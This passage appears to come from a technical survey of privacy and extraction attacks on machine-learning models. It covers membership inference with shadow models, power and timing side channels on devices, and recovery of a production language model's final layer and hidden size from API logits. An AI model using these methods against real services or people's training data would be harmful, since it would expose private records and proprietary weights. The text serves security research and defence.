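The accuracy figures also depend on half the test records being members. In the Google shopping experiment, the attack flagged nearly all the members, and about 94% of the records it flagged were members, so it also flagged about 6% of the non-members. If only one record in 100 had been a member, the attack would have flagged that one and about six non-members, and only about 14% of the flagged records would have been members.

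### Two bell curves for each record

For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, judge an attack by how many members it identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members, for example one in 1,000. The simple rule fails this test. On a classifier that got 92% of new photographs right, the rule was correct about 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was correct only 48% of the time, because a photograph that is easy to classify has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it.

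Their own attack, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, measures how much membership matters for each record separately. The attacker trains many shadow models on random halves of a pool of data, so that about half of the models have seen any given record. If q is the probability a model gives to the correct label, the attacker calculates the score

s = log(q / (1 − q))

because these scores roughly follow a bell curve, while the probabilities themselves don't. They fit one Gaussian to the scores from the models trained with the record and another to the scores from the models trained without it. Then they ask the target about the record, calculate its score, and compare the two likelihoods:

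Λ = p(s | μ_in, σ_in) / p(s | μ_out, σ_out)

A ratio above 1 favours membership. In practice the attacker sets a much higher threshold to keep false alarms rare.

Suppose the target gives the correct label for a photograph with a probability of 98%, which is a score of 3.9. The shadow models trained with the photograph have an average score of 4, those trained without it have an average of 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the ratio is then

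((3.9 − 2)² − (3.9 − 4)²) / 2 ≈ 1.8

so the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of membership. Now take a second photograph that is easy to classify. The target again gives a probability of 98%, but this time the shadow models average 5 with the photograph and 4 without it. The same calculation gives about −0.6, or odds of nearly 2 to 1 against membership. The target's answers are identical in the two cases, so without the profile the attacker couldn't tell them apart.

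The calculation is the same as in a template attack on a secret with two possible values. Each Gaussian is a template, which the attacker estimates from training runs instead of device recordings. Carlini and colleagues derive the test from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a general result in statistics, and don't present it as a template attack, so the parallel is an interpretation of their method. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) does describe LiRA in two stages, a preliminary phase that estimates the distributions and then a test on the target's output.

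The parallel is weaker for noise. A chip produces fresh noise every time it runs, so an attacker can record more traces and average it out. In membership inference, most of the noise comes from which other records were in the training data and the order in which the model saw them. The target was trained only once, so repeating a query gives the same answer and doesn't average out this noise.

Attackers can learn a little more from the target by querying it with mirrored or slightly shifted versions of a photograph. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from the architecture experiments, this raised the share of members that LiRA caught from 5.6% to 8.4% at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. Eighteen versions gave the full improvement, and 162 did no better.

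The next table shows the share of members each attack identified at that false-alarm rate. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs with 100 categories, and the text model is a small language model trained on sentences from Wikipedia.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule based on the loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack | 0.3% | 1.6% | Not applicable |
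| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

These profiles also work fairly well when the shadow models differ from the target. When Carlini and colleagues attacked one image classifier using shadow models with a smaller or larger architecture from the same family, the share of members identified fell only from 5% to 4%. Shadow models trained on entirely different photographs from the target's worked as well as ones whose training data overlapped with the target's, provided the photographs came from the same source. With photographs from another source, the attack identified fewer members.

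Success varies a good deal between models and between records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the attack works better when a model's loss on new data is higher relative to its loss on training data. Overfitting measured by accuracy doesn't fully explain the variation, because Carlini and colleagues found that one model was 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same gap in accuracy between training data and new data. Unusual records, such as photographs with the wrong label, are the easiest to detect.

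Training shadow models for small image classifiers takes little compute. Each CIFAR model took about six minutes to train, so one machine could produce 256 of them in about 26 hours.

### Reconstructing one missing record

Shadow models can also help an attacker recover the contents of a record if the attacker already knows nearly everything else. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who has the finished weights and knows the training algorithm, its settings and every training record except one. In the standard version of the experiment, the attacker also knows the initial weights.

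A simple average shows why knowing all the other records helps an attacker. If the average age of five people is 40 and four of their ages add up to 150, the fifth person must be 50. Balle and colleagues prove that an attacker with this knowledge can similarly solve for the missing record exactly in linear regression and several related models.

Neural networks have no such formula, so the attacker builds a profile. They train thousands of shadow models, each on the known records plus a different stand-in for the missing one. They train another network, the reconstructor, to output the stand-in image used to train a shadow model, given that model's weights. In the attack phase, they give the reconstructor the target's weights to reconstruct the missing record. The profile is about as faithful as it could be, because the shadow models differ from the target only in the secret record.

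The researchers tested this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared each reconstruction with the most similar image the attacker already had, because a reconstruction no closer than that would prove little. For the photographs, the average squared error was 0.0049, versus 0.0291 for the most similar known image. For the digits, the figures were 0.0089 and 0.0232. The attack needed about 8,000 shadow models for the digits and 10,000 for the photographs before its reconstructions had lower error than the known images.

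Even with this much help, reading the weights was hard. The photograph classifier had about 55,000 weights, and the reconstructor that read them had 226 million. The attacker didn't strictly need the weights, though, because a reconstructor trained only on the models' logits for a few hundred other images also beat the nearest-image comparison.

The attack failed when the attacker didn't know the starting weights. The error for photographs rose to 0.0931, which is worse than picking the most similar known image. For the digits, Balle and colleagues tried to account for the unknown weights with a broad profile of 5 million shadow models, using 500 starting points for each of 10,000 stand-ins. This didn't help at all. Broader profiles had made several failing attacks on ciphers work, but here the variation between training runs seems to have hidden the effect of a single record.

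Balle and colleagues call their attacker unrealistic. They chose such a strong one because a defence that stops it will also stop weaker attackers. In their tests, differential privacy, which adds noise during training, did stop it. The assumption that the attacker knows the model's starting weights is more realistic than it looks, though, because a developer who adapts a published model starts from weights that anyone can download.

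### The price of a shadow language model

An attacker can buy a second chip for little money, but a shadow copy of a large language model requires a training run on trillions of tokens of similar text. Rakin puts the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. At $100 million each, the 128 shadow models in a typical strong attack would cost about $13 billion. Researchers have therefore had to run the full attack on much smaller models.

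Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this kind, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained more than 4,000 models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on text from a public collection called C4. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights. Most attacks used LiRA with 128 shadow models, and any given record was in the training data of half of them.

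The researchers report the AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For the results below, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, with each record used once, as is common for large models.

| Weights in the target | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
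| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

So the attack works, but not well. Its AUC is below 0.76 on all of these models. A single trace would give 0.76 in the earlier example of a chip that leaks 4 for one value and 5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker could make up for weak evidence from the chip by recording 14 traces, but has only one target when attacking the language model.

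More shadow models would not have changed the result much. Hayes and colleagues' final doubling of the number of shadow models improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeating training data made a much bigger difference. For a model with 44 million weights, the attack's AUC was 0.620 when the model was trained on all its data once, and 0.744 when it was trained on half the data twice. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes through the data.

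The table shows no clear trend with model size, partly because the larger models also trained on more text. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text, the larger ones were consistently more vulnerable. A model a thousand times larger would have much more capacity to memorise text but would also train on far more of it, so its vulnerability is hard to predict.

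An acceptable AUC can also hide unreliable decisions about individual records. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 302 million weights 127 times on the same records, changing only their random order. They used an unusually small dataset, which makes the attack easier. The AUC was steady at about 0.75. But at a 2% false-alarm rate, the attack's decisions on 18.4% of the members were statistically no different from coin tosses, so it identified each of these records as a member in only about half of the 127 models. The order of the data may be part of the reason, because records that came late in training were generally easier to detect.

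### No message to test the answer on

An attacker who recovers a cipher key can test it on one message, but usually needs the developer's own records to confirm a guess about membership. Balle and colleagues describe an exception. If training involves no randomness and the attacker knows all the other records, they can train one model with each candidate added and see which matches the target exactly. Doing this for a commercial language model would require the developer's entire dataset and a great deal of computing power.

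An attacker who can't check the test's answers needs to know how often it is wrong. Measuring that requires records that were definitely not in the training data but otherwise resemble the records that were. These are hard to find when a model has trained on a large part of the public internet, so many researchers have overestimated how well their attacks work.

Researchers commonly used dates as a shortcut, treating texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. According to Hayes and colleagues, the reported AUCs for attacks tested this way were around 0.8. But old and new texts also differ in subject and style, so a program could classify many news articles correctly just from the events they mention.

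Das and colleagues found that simple classifiers beat the published attacks on several of these test sets without using the language model at all, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). When members and non-members come from the same source, most attacks that don't use shadow models do little better than chance. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports this result for five common attacks on models with up to 12 billion weights.

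In reply, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) accept in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that apparent successes usually came from badly designed tests, but they look for conditions in which attacks do succeed. Hayes and colleagues reply with experiments that split the data at random, so differences in date can't explain the results. The AUCs are modest, but the experiments show that language models do leak membership and that the weaker attacks miss part of the evidence.

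### A coin flip for each document

Banaei and colleagues went further and repeated one late stage of a released model's training, covering 50 billion tokens, with some of their own documents inserted. The model, OLMo 2 1B, is an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and the order in which it was used. Banaei and colleagues matched 7,814 pairs of documents by type, length and difficulty, then used a coin flip to decide which document in each pair to insert.

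The comparison was the institute's original run, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. This is the closest anyone has come to an identical profiling device for a language model of this size. A real attacker would not have it, so the researchers also tested comparisons that an attacker might be able to get. The table gives results for documents that were new to the model and that it was trained on only once.

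| What the attacker compares the target with | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best method) | 0.566 | Not reported |
| The public version from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Using a different random order weakened the attack very little. But the third comparison used exactly the same dataset as the target, and getting that data is the hard part. An outsider who had to reconstruct it from a published description would probably do worse.

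Even the ideal comparison gave weak evidence about a single document. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 3.8% of the inserted documents. If two in every 1,000 candidates were in the training data, fewer than one in 100 flagged documents would be. Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. The attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, provided the attacker could set the threshold using other StackExchange posts that were certainly not in the training data. Repetition also helped, and the attack caught roughly 79% of scientific papers that the model had been trained on eight times.

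Most of the text inserted in the experiment came from scientific papers on arXiv, a public archive. After training, the model gave each token of arXiv papers that were not inserted about 4% more probability on average. Inserting a paper added only about another 2%. An attacker who compared the two models without checking similar papers that were not inserted could easily mistake a general improvement on scientific writing for evidence that a particular paper was in the training data. The constant offset in the chip example misled the attacker in the same way.

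Some of the evidence also fades with further training. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of it. The later training that turned the model into a chatbot preserved 89% of the average effect.

Collections of documents are much easier to test than single ones. When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 documents, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.990. All the documents share the same secret, which is whether the developer used the collection, so their scores give the attacker the repeated measurements that a single document doesn't provide. A publisher who suspects that a company trained on its whole archive is in a much better position than a patient asking about one medical record. The publisher still needs similar texts that the company certainly didn't use, and adding more documents doesn't remove an error like the one with the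 arXiv papers.

### When the comparison model is free

If the developer adapted a published model, the attacker can download the original and use it as an example of a model trained without the record. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) does this by running the record once through each model and comparing the probabilities they give to its tokens, so it needs no shadow models. The attacker needs access to those probabilities, which some services don't return.

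A single public model supplies only a small part of a profile. It gives the attacker one example of a model trained without the record and none of a model trained with it, so they can't estimate how much that record's scores vary. Comparisons with a reference model can still work on models so large that training shadow models would be extremely expensive. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested attacks on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning it on the Asclepius dataset. At a 1% false alarm rate, a simple comparison with a reference model caught 12.2% of the members, while the paper's own method caught 6.6%.

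## Testing for training data with power measurements

A membership test usually needs a model's answers, and preferably its probabilities. A small device may reveal neither. For example, a sensor with a built-in classifier might only switch on a motor or a lamp. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, therefore test for membership using only the device's power consumption. They train shadow models, as in the attacks on model outputs, but run them on a board the attacker controls and record its power use. They then train a classifier on these recordings and apply it to power traces from the target.

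The attacker needs physical access to the device and must be able to feed it the record being tested and measure the power it draws in response. They also need a board with the same hardware, knowledge of the model's architecture, and other data from the same source as the training data. They must know the record's true category, for example that a picture shows a cat. They don't need the model's weights or any of its outputs.

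### Building the profile

The targets were image classifiers on two microcontrollers, the 32-bit STM32F3 and the slower 8-bit XMEGA. Sanjaya and Mishra used four sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), and two sets of photographs (CIFAR-10 and the larger, more varied CINIC-10). They shrank every image to 16 by 16 pixels and removed the colour. For each set, they trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one, in which every neuron uses all the outputs of the previous layer. They trained each target on 2,000 images. The fully connected network has only about 43,000 weights.

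To profile each target, the researchers trained four shadow models on 2,000 images each and held out another 2,000 per model. Running each shadow model on its 4,000 images gave 16,000 labelled traces in total. Each trace averaged five measurements of the same image.

They then looked for the part of the trace that depended most on membership. At every point they fitted one Gaussian to the traces of members and another to the traces of non-members, and calculated how far apart the two were:

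D = ½ [KL(p_in ‖ p_out) + KL(p_out ‖ p_in)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the first distribution when the readings come from it. In the earlier example of a chip that leaks 4 for one value and 5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, D is 0.5, which is the average evidence from one trace.

These Gaussians are in effect templates for "in" and "out", but Sanjaya and Mishra use them only to choose a stretch of the trace. They compress that stretch to 50 numbers and train a separate classifier for each image category.

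The strongest evidence was near the end of the run, where the program picks the category with the highest score. A typical program goes through the scores and stores a new value whenever it finds a higher one, so its activity depends on the scores. For the fully connected CINIC-10 network on the STM32F3, this step alone gave an AUC of 0.87, and including the last layers raised it to 0.91. The final step is also the same in every model, unlike the layers, whose weights differ, which may help explain why a profile of the shadow models works on the target.

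### How well the attack works

The table gives the AUC for each network. The label-only attack uses the model's chosen category and measures how far it can alter an image before that category changes. The last column is for the usual shadow-model attack, which uses the model's probabilities.

| Network and images | Correct on training / new images | Power, STM32F3 | Power, XMEGA | Labels only | Probabilities |
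|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 100% / 92% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 100% / 83% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 85% / 25% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Fully connected, CINIC-10 | 94% / 19% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 100% / 95% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Convolutional, FashionMNIST | 100% / 82% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
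| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 84% / 32% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional, CINIC-10 | 79% / 24% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The power attack never did better than the attack on the probabilities, but in two of the 16 cases it came within 0.01. It beat the label-only attack in 11 cases, even though that attack used 256 reference models.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the power attack found 20% of the members in its best case on the STM32F3, compared with 39% for the attack on the probabilities. If one candidate in 100 were a member, only about one in six of the records the power attack flagged would be members. On MNIST, the power attack found between 1.4% and 3% of the members at the same false-positive rate, compared with 1% for guessing.

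### Overfitting as the source of the leak

The best result came from a network that classified 94% of its training images correctly but only 19% of new ones. An attacker could do well against such a network just by calling an image a member whenever the network classifies it correctly. Sanjaya and Mishra report that this rule correctly identifies about 93% of members and 81% of non-members. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of those two rates, which is 0.87 here.

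The power traces seem to reveal much of the same information. From a trace alone, a classifier identified the model's predicted category 62% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common one. An attacker who knows the true category can then judge whether the model was right, which is probably one reason the attack requires the true category. The traces also gave some indication of how confident the model was.

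To test whether the attack detected more than correctness, Sanjaya and Mishra repeated it on only the images that the models had classified correctly. The best AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.69, and for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network it fell from 0.80 to 0.60. So correctness accounts for much of the leak but not all of it. The evidence for the rest is weaker, because the CINIC-10 network classified only about 390 of its 2,000 non-members correctly.

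They also varied the amount of training data for the fully connected MNIST network. Every version classified at least 99.9% of its training images correctly, so the versions differed mainly in how well they classified new images.

| Training images | New images classified correctly | AUC from probabilities | AUC from power, STM32F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 84% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
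| 1,000 | 90% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 92% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 5,000 | 95% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The power attack and the attack on the model's answers weaken together. The power trace appears to contain a degraded version of the information in the answers, so hiding them doesn't remove the leak, because the chip still has to compute them. But a model that memorises little of its training data leaks little through either its answers or its power use. In these experiments, a developer could have tested the model's probabilities to get a rough upper limit on how well the power attack would work.

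Suppressing the leak from the final step would not be enough either. When Sanjaya and Mishra cut that step out of the traces, the AUC for the fully connected CINIC-10 network stayed at 0.91. The AUC fell more for the convolutional networks, including a drop from 0.75 to 0.67 for the CIFAR-10 network.

### Changing the data or the board

An attacker who lacks data from the same source as the target's training data may still be able to build a profile from a similar dataset. A CIFAR-10 profile gave an AUC of 0.86 on the fully connected CINIC-10 network, compared with 0.91 for a matching profile. A CINIC-10 profile gave 0.77 on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.80. Both datasets contain photographs in similar categories, and both target networks were badly overfitted. Between dissimilar datasets, such as digits and photographs, the profiles mostly did little better than guessing.

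It is less clear whether a profile works on another copy of the board. Sanjaya and Mishra assume that the attacker profiles a separate board, but they don't say that they used two boards of either type, and they report no test of a profile from one on another. Their results show that a profile can carry over to a model with different weights, which is like attacking a new key on the same chip. In Bhasin and colleagues' attacks on AES, changing only the key made little difference, but changing the device as well made the attack much harder.

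The attack's scores could all shift up or down together, even without a known change of board. For the fully connected MNIST network on the XMEGA, the classifier flagged 65% of members and 49% of non-members at its default threshold. On the STM32F3, it flagged 15% and 10%. The AUC was 0.62 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. A real attacker has to choose a threshold in advance, and the figures for a 1% false-positive rate hold only if they choose it correctly.

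Measurement noise was a smaller problem. In one test, adding artificial noise as strong as the variation in the traces lowered the AUC for the fully connected CINIC-10 network only to about 0.85. An attacker can also repeat a noisy measurement, but cannot repeat the target's training.

### Timing and counters instead of a probe

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attack, needs only a program running on the same processor core as the model, not a probe. It exploits AMX, the Intel unit for multiplying matrices that also leaked the positions of zero weights. AMX saves power by shutting down in stages when idle, so a multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit is warm and up to 20,000 if it has been idle for a long time. A program can tell whether another program has just used AMX by timing its own multiplication.

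This reveals membership only if the model does less work on familiar inputs. An early-exit model stops at an intermediate layer when it is confident, which happens more often with training examples. The attacker submits a record, then times a matrix multiplication on AMX. A slow multiplication suggests that the model stopped early and that the record was in the training data.

Kalyanapu and colleagues correctly determined whether an input was in the training data 81% of the time on a 24-layer Transformer that could stop after layer 12. They identified 78% of the members and wrongly flagged 16% of the non-members. On a small convolutional network, they could tell an early exit from a full run 99.7% of the time. Adding padding to make both paths take equally long didn't help, because AMX still cooled down while the padding ran.

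GateBleed requires much less profiling than the power attack. For the convolutional network, the attacker only needs a threshold halfway between the average times for the two paths. The assumption that members exit early then replaces a learned profile, much as an assumed leakage model does in correlation analysis.

A follow-up article by Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026), also called *GATEBLEED*, describes the 81% as an upper bound for the conditions they tested. It reports 99% accuracy in identifying members on an early-exit MNIST network. That is remarkably high for digits, where Sanjaya and Mishra's power attack reached an AUC of only 0.79 on a network trained on 200 images. Reaching 99% would require nearly all members to exit early and nearly all non-members to continue.

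The article's results table lists the Transformer as a billion-parameter model, but the dimensions published in 2025 imply only about ten million weights in its 24 layers. The article reports a training set of 784 sentences, so this model may also have memorised much of its data.

Intel confirmed the timing leak, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024. The update removes only the longest wake-up delays. Kalyanapu and colleagues report that the membership attack still works on a shared core.

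Most models don't exit early. Ghost-Trace, an attack from 2026, works on these models by reading a GPU's performance counters, which count events inside the chip. Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) report in *TranScope* that Ghost-Trace can detect membership in image classifiers without their outputs, although the attacker's program has to share the machine with the model. They also report that it is less accurate than their own method, TranScope, which uses the more numerous counters on a CPU. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because TranScope mainly distinguishes familiar kinds of data from unfamiliar ones.

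### What this means for larger models

A company is unlikely to sell a classifier that gets 81% of new images wrong. The MNIST network with 5,000 training images is closer to a usable product, and it leaked little. The power attack is therefore a greater concern for small models trained on a few sensitive records, such as one in a medical sensor whose developer had data from only a few hundred patients.

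Large language models usually reveal less about whether an example was in their training data, as Hayes and colleagues' modest AUCs showed. If power traces again carry a degraded version of the outputs, membership tests that use the traces would do even worse.

They would also be harder to record on a GPU, and a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens instead of ten categories. But a model's internal activity could contain evidence that its outputs don't. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) looks for such evidence in hidden states and attention patterns, which show how strongly the model relates each token to the others. That requires access to the model's internal values, and a power trace reflects them only imprecisely.

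*TranScope* reports that hardware leakage grows with model size. Kalyanapu and colleagues used CPU counters to reach 99% accuracy on a language model with 2.8 billion weights. But in that test the "members" were film reviews and the "non-members" were random sequences of tokens. In other tests they compared medical research texts with emails from the energy company Enron.

Kalyanapu and colleagues trace the leak to the tokenizer, the software that turns text into token IDs. It tends to give common words low IDs that are close together, so their entries are stored near each other in memory. Rare words have more scattered IDs, and looking them up causes extra work that the counters record.

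For language models, Kalyanapu and colleagues treat detecting unfamiliar text as equivalent to membership inference, but the two can give very different results. A new film review would use mostly the same common words as one from the training data, so it should leave much the same pattern in the counters. Accuracy also doesn't consistently increase with model size. On GPT-2, it fell from 100% for the version with 355 million weights to 82% for the one with 1.5 billion.

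## Computing or copying a model from its answers

In earlier experiments, attackers who wanted a model's weights had a probe or a program on the victim's machine. A customer of an online service has neither, but every answer they receive is computed using the weights. Researchers have used only such answers to compute one layer of several commercial language models and most or all of some very small networks. A competitor can also train its own model on the answers, which may behave much like the original without having any of its weights. Neither method requires a side channel or a profiling phase.

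### Why logits reveal the last layer

The last layer of a language model is the easiest to compute from the model's answers because its outputs, the logits z = Wh, come out of the model almost unchanged. The weight matrix W is fixed, and the hidden state h is much shorter than the list of logits. In the small Llama model from the Raspberry Pi attack, the 2,048 numbers in h determine 128,256 logits, so the logits can't all vary independently.

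Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The weights for the first token are 1 and 0, those for the second are 0 and 1, and those for the third are 1 and 1. The logits are then h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂, so the third is the sum of the other two for every prompt. Every answer the model can give therefore lies on the same plane in a three-dimensional graph with one axis per logit.

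An outsider can find the hidden size without knowing the weights. Say three prompts produce the hidden states (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, −1). The outsider sees only the logits, which are (3, 1, 4), (1, 2, 3) and (2, −1, 1). The third answer equals the first minus the second, and every later answer will also be a combination of the first two, so the outsider can conclude that the hidden state has two numbers. In a real model, the number of independent answers also stops rising at the hidden size, if the prompts are varied enough.

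The answers also partly reveal the weights. The outsider can use the first two answers as the two columns of a table.

| Token | True weights | Outsider's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Second | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Third | 1, 1 | 4, 3 |

With the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), the outsider's table gives exactly the three answers above. It is wrong as a list of numbers but equivalent as a layer. In general, for any square table G that has an inverse,

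z = Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

and since nobody outside the model sees h, no number of answers can distinguish W from WG. For a model the size of the small Llama, G contains about 4.2 million numbers, so about 1.6% of the information in the 263 million weights stays undetermined.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to attack commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the logits of a standard Transformer. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, which can narrow the ambiguity in W to a rotation and leave about half as many numbers undetermined. But Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to exploit this on a large model.

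Computers round the logits, so in practice no answer is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much a set of answers varies in each independent direction. For a model with a hidden size of 2,048, the variation drops sharply after about 2,048 directions, and the rest is rounding error.

They first tested the method on six open models whose dimensions they could check. It found the hidden size to within one for five of them, including a Llama model with 65 billion weights. For GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 directions in practice at its normal precision. The method had therefore measured the part of the hidden state that affected the answers. On the 65-billion-weight Llama, the typical error per weight, after allowing for G, was 0.00005, compared with about 0.02 for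 randomly chosen weights.

### What the attack recovered and what it cost

Carlini and colleagues then tried five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
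| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The researchers recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage, and did not recover it for the other three models in order to protect their weights. They deleted the data afterwards and agreed not to publish the hidden sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. In the same month, however, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently described the same weakness and estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

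Finlayson and colleagues see the weakness as partly useful. Each model's answers lie in their own region of the space of possible logits, like the plane in the three-token example, and even small changes to the weights move that region. A customer could use the region as a fingerprint to check which model a service is running, or whether the provider has changed it without notice.

This was the first time anyone had taken precise weights from a commercial language model, but those weights were a small part of the model. In the 65-billion-weight Llama, for example, the last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. The hidden size is more informative because it gives some indication of the size of the whole model.

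The attack needs the logits, or enough score information to reconstruct them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on AI services, notes that the interface determines how much an attacker can observe. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that major models no longer allow the queries the attack used, although slower ways to reconstruct the logits may remain. The protection therefore comes mainly from the interface, because the last layers of newer models generally have the same weakness.

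### Why the method stops after one layer

An attacker who has recovered the last layer can compute the hidden states from the logits, apart from the ambiguity in G. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer below by treating these hidden states as its outputs and repeating the process. The method depends on flat regions, and the earlier layers bend these regions because they apply activation functions and other operations as well as weighted sums.

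Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that a better algorithm could not recover the missing information, because the answers don't contain it. Khilar built a toy model with a hidden size of 64 and one extra layer below the last. The inputs to the extra layer varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions, so the answers left undetermined 87.5% of the information in one of its tables, which had 2,048 weights. An attacker with a probe has the same difficulty with a weight whose input is always zero.

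Khilar also widened the extra layer from 32 neurons to 34 without changing any answer, by adding two neurons that cancelled each other out. So even someone who knew every answer the toy model could give would not know its architecture.

The 87.5% figure depends on the choice of 8 directions, and a real model's inputs probably vary much more. Khilar leaves open whether anyone can prove a similar limit for realistic architectures. But the toy model shows that two networks can behave identically while differing in most of their weights.

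### How the bends in a small network reveal its weights

An attacker can reach deeper layers if the network accepts any numbers as input and uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear. As an input changes steadily, a graph of the output forms straight segments joined at bends, which occur where some neuron's sum passes through zero.

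Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 3 and applies ReLU, and the network then multiplies the result by 3:

y = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 3)

While the sum is negative, y stays at 0. Once the sum is positive, raising x₁ by 1 raises y by 6, and raising x₂ by 1 lowers y by 3. An attacker who measures how these rates change at the bend, from 0 and 0 to 6 and −3, learns that the first weight is −2 times the second. The position of the bend then gives the bias relative to the weights.

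The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 2 and −1, with the result later multiplied by 3, or 4 and −2, with the result later multiplied by 1.5. This doesn't affect a copy, because both versions always give the same answer.

The sign is harder to recover. Researchers call the proportions between a neuron's weights and bias its signature. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), which attacks a defence against this kind of extraction, explains that multiplying the weights and bias by a negative number leaves the signature unchanged but makes the neuron active on the wrong side of the bend. In the example, the attacker can infer the sign from which side is flat. In a larger network, other neurons are active on both sides, so neither side is flat. If the attacker had to try every combination of signs in a layer of 256 neurons, they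 would have to test 2²⁵⁶ combinations, as many as there are 256-bit cipher keys.

The attack on Intel's SGX enclave also relied on finding inputs at which a neuron's sum crossed a threshold, but it required a side channel to detect the crossing, which in a ReLU network is visible in the answers.

### From three layers to eight

As in the attacks that use a chip's emissions, the attacker has to recover the layers in order, and errors in one layer carry over to the next.

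Carlini and others published the basic method in 2020, but their search for the signs took exponential time, so each extra neuron could double the work. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced the search with methods that take polynomial time, so the work grows only as some power of the number of neurons. It demonstrated them on a network with eight hidden layers (those between the input and the final output) of 256 neurons each. However, these methods assumed that the attacker already had the correct signatures.

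Recovering the signatures was a separate obstacle. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods could barely get through the first three layers. The measurements often didn't supply enough independent equations to determine all the weights, and the deeper layers added noise.

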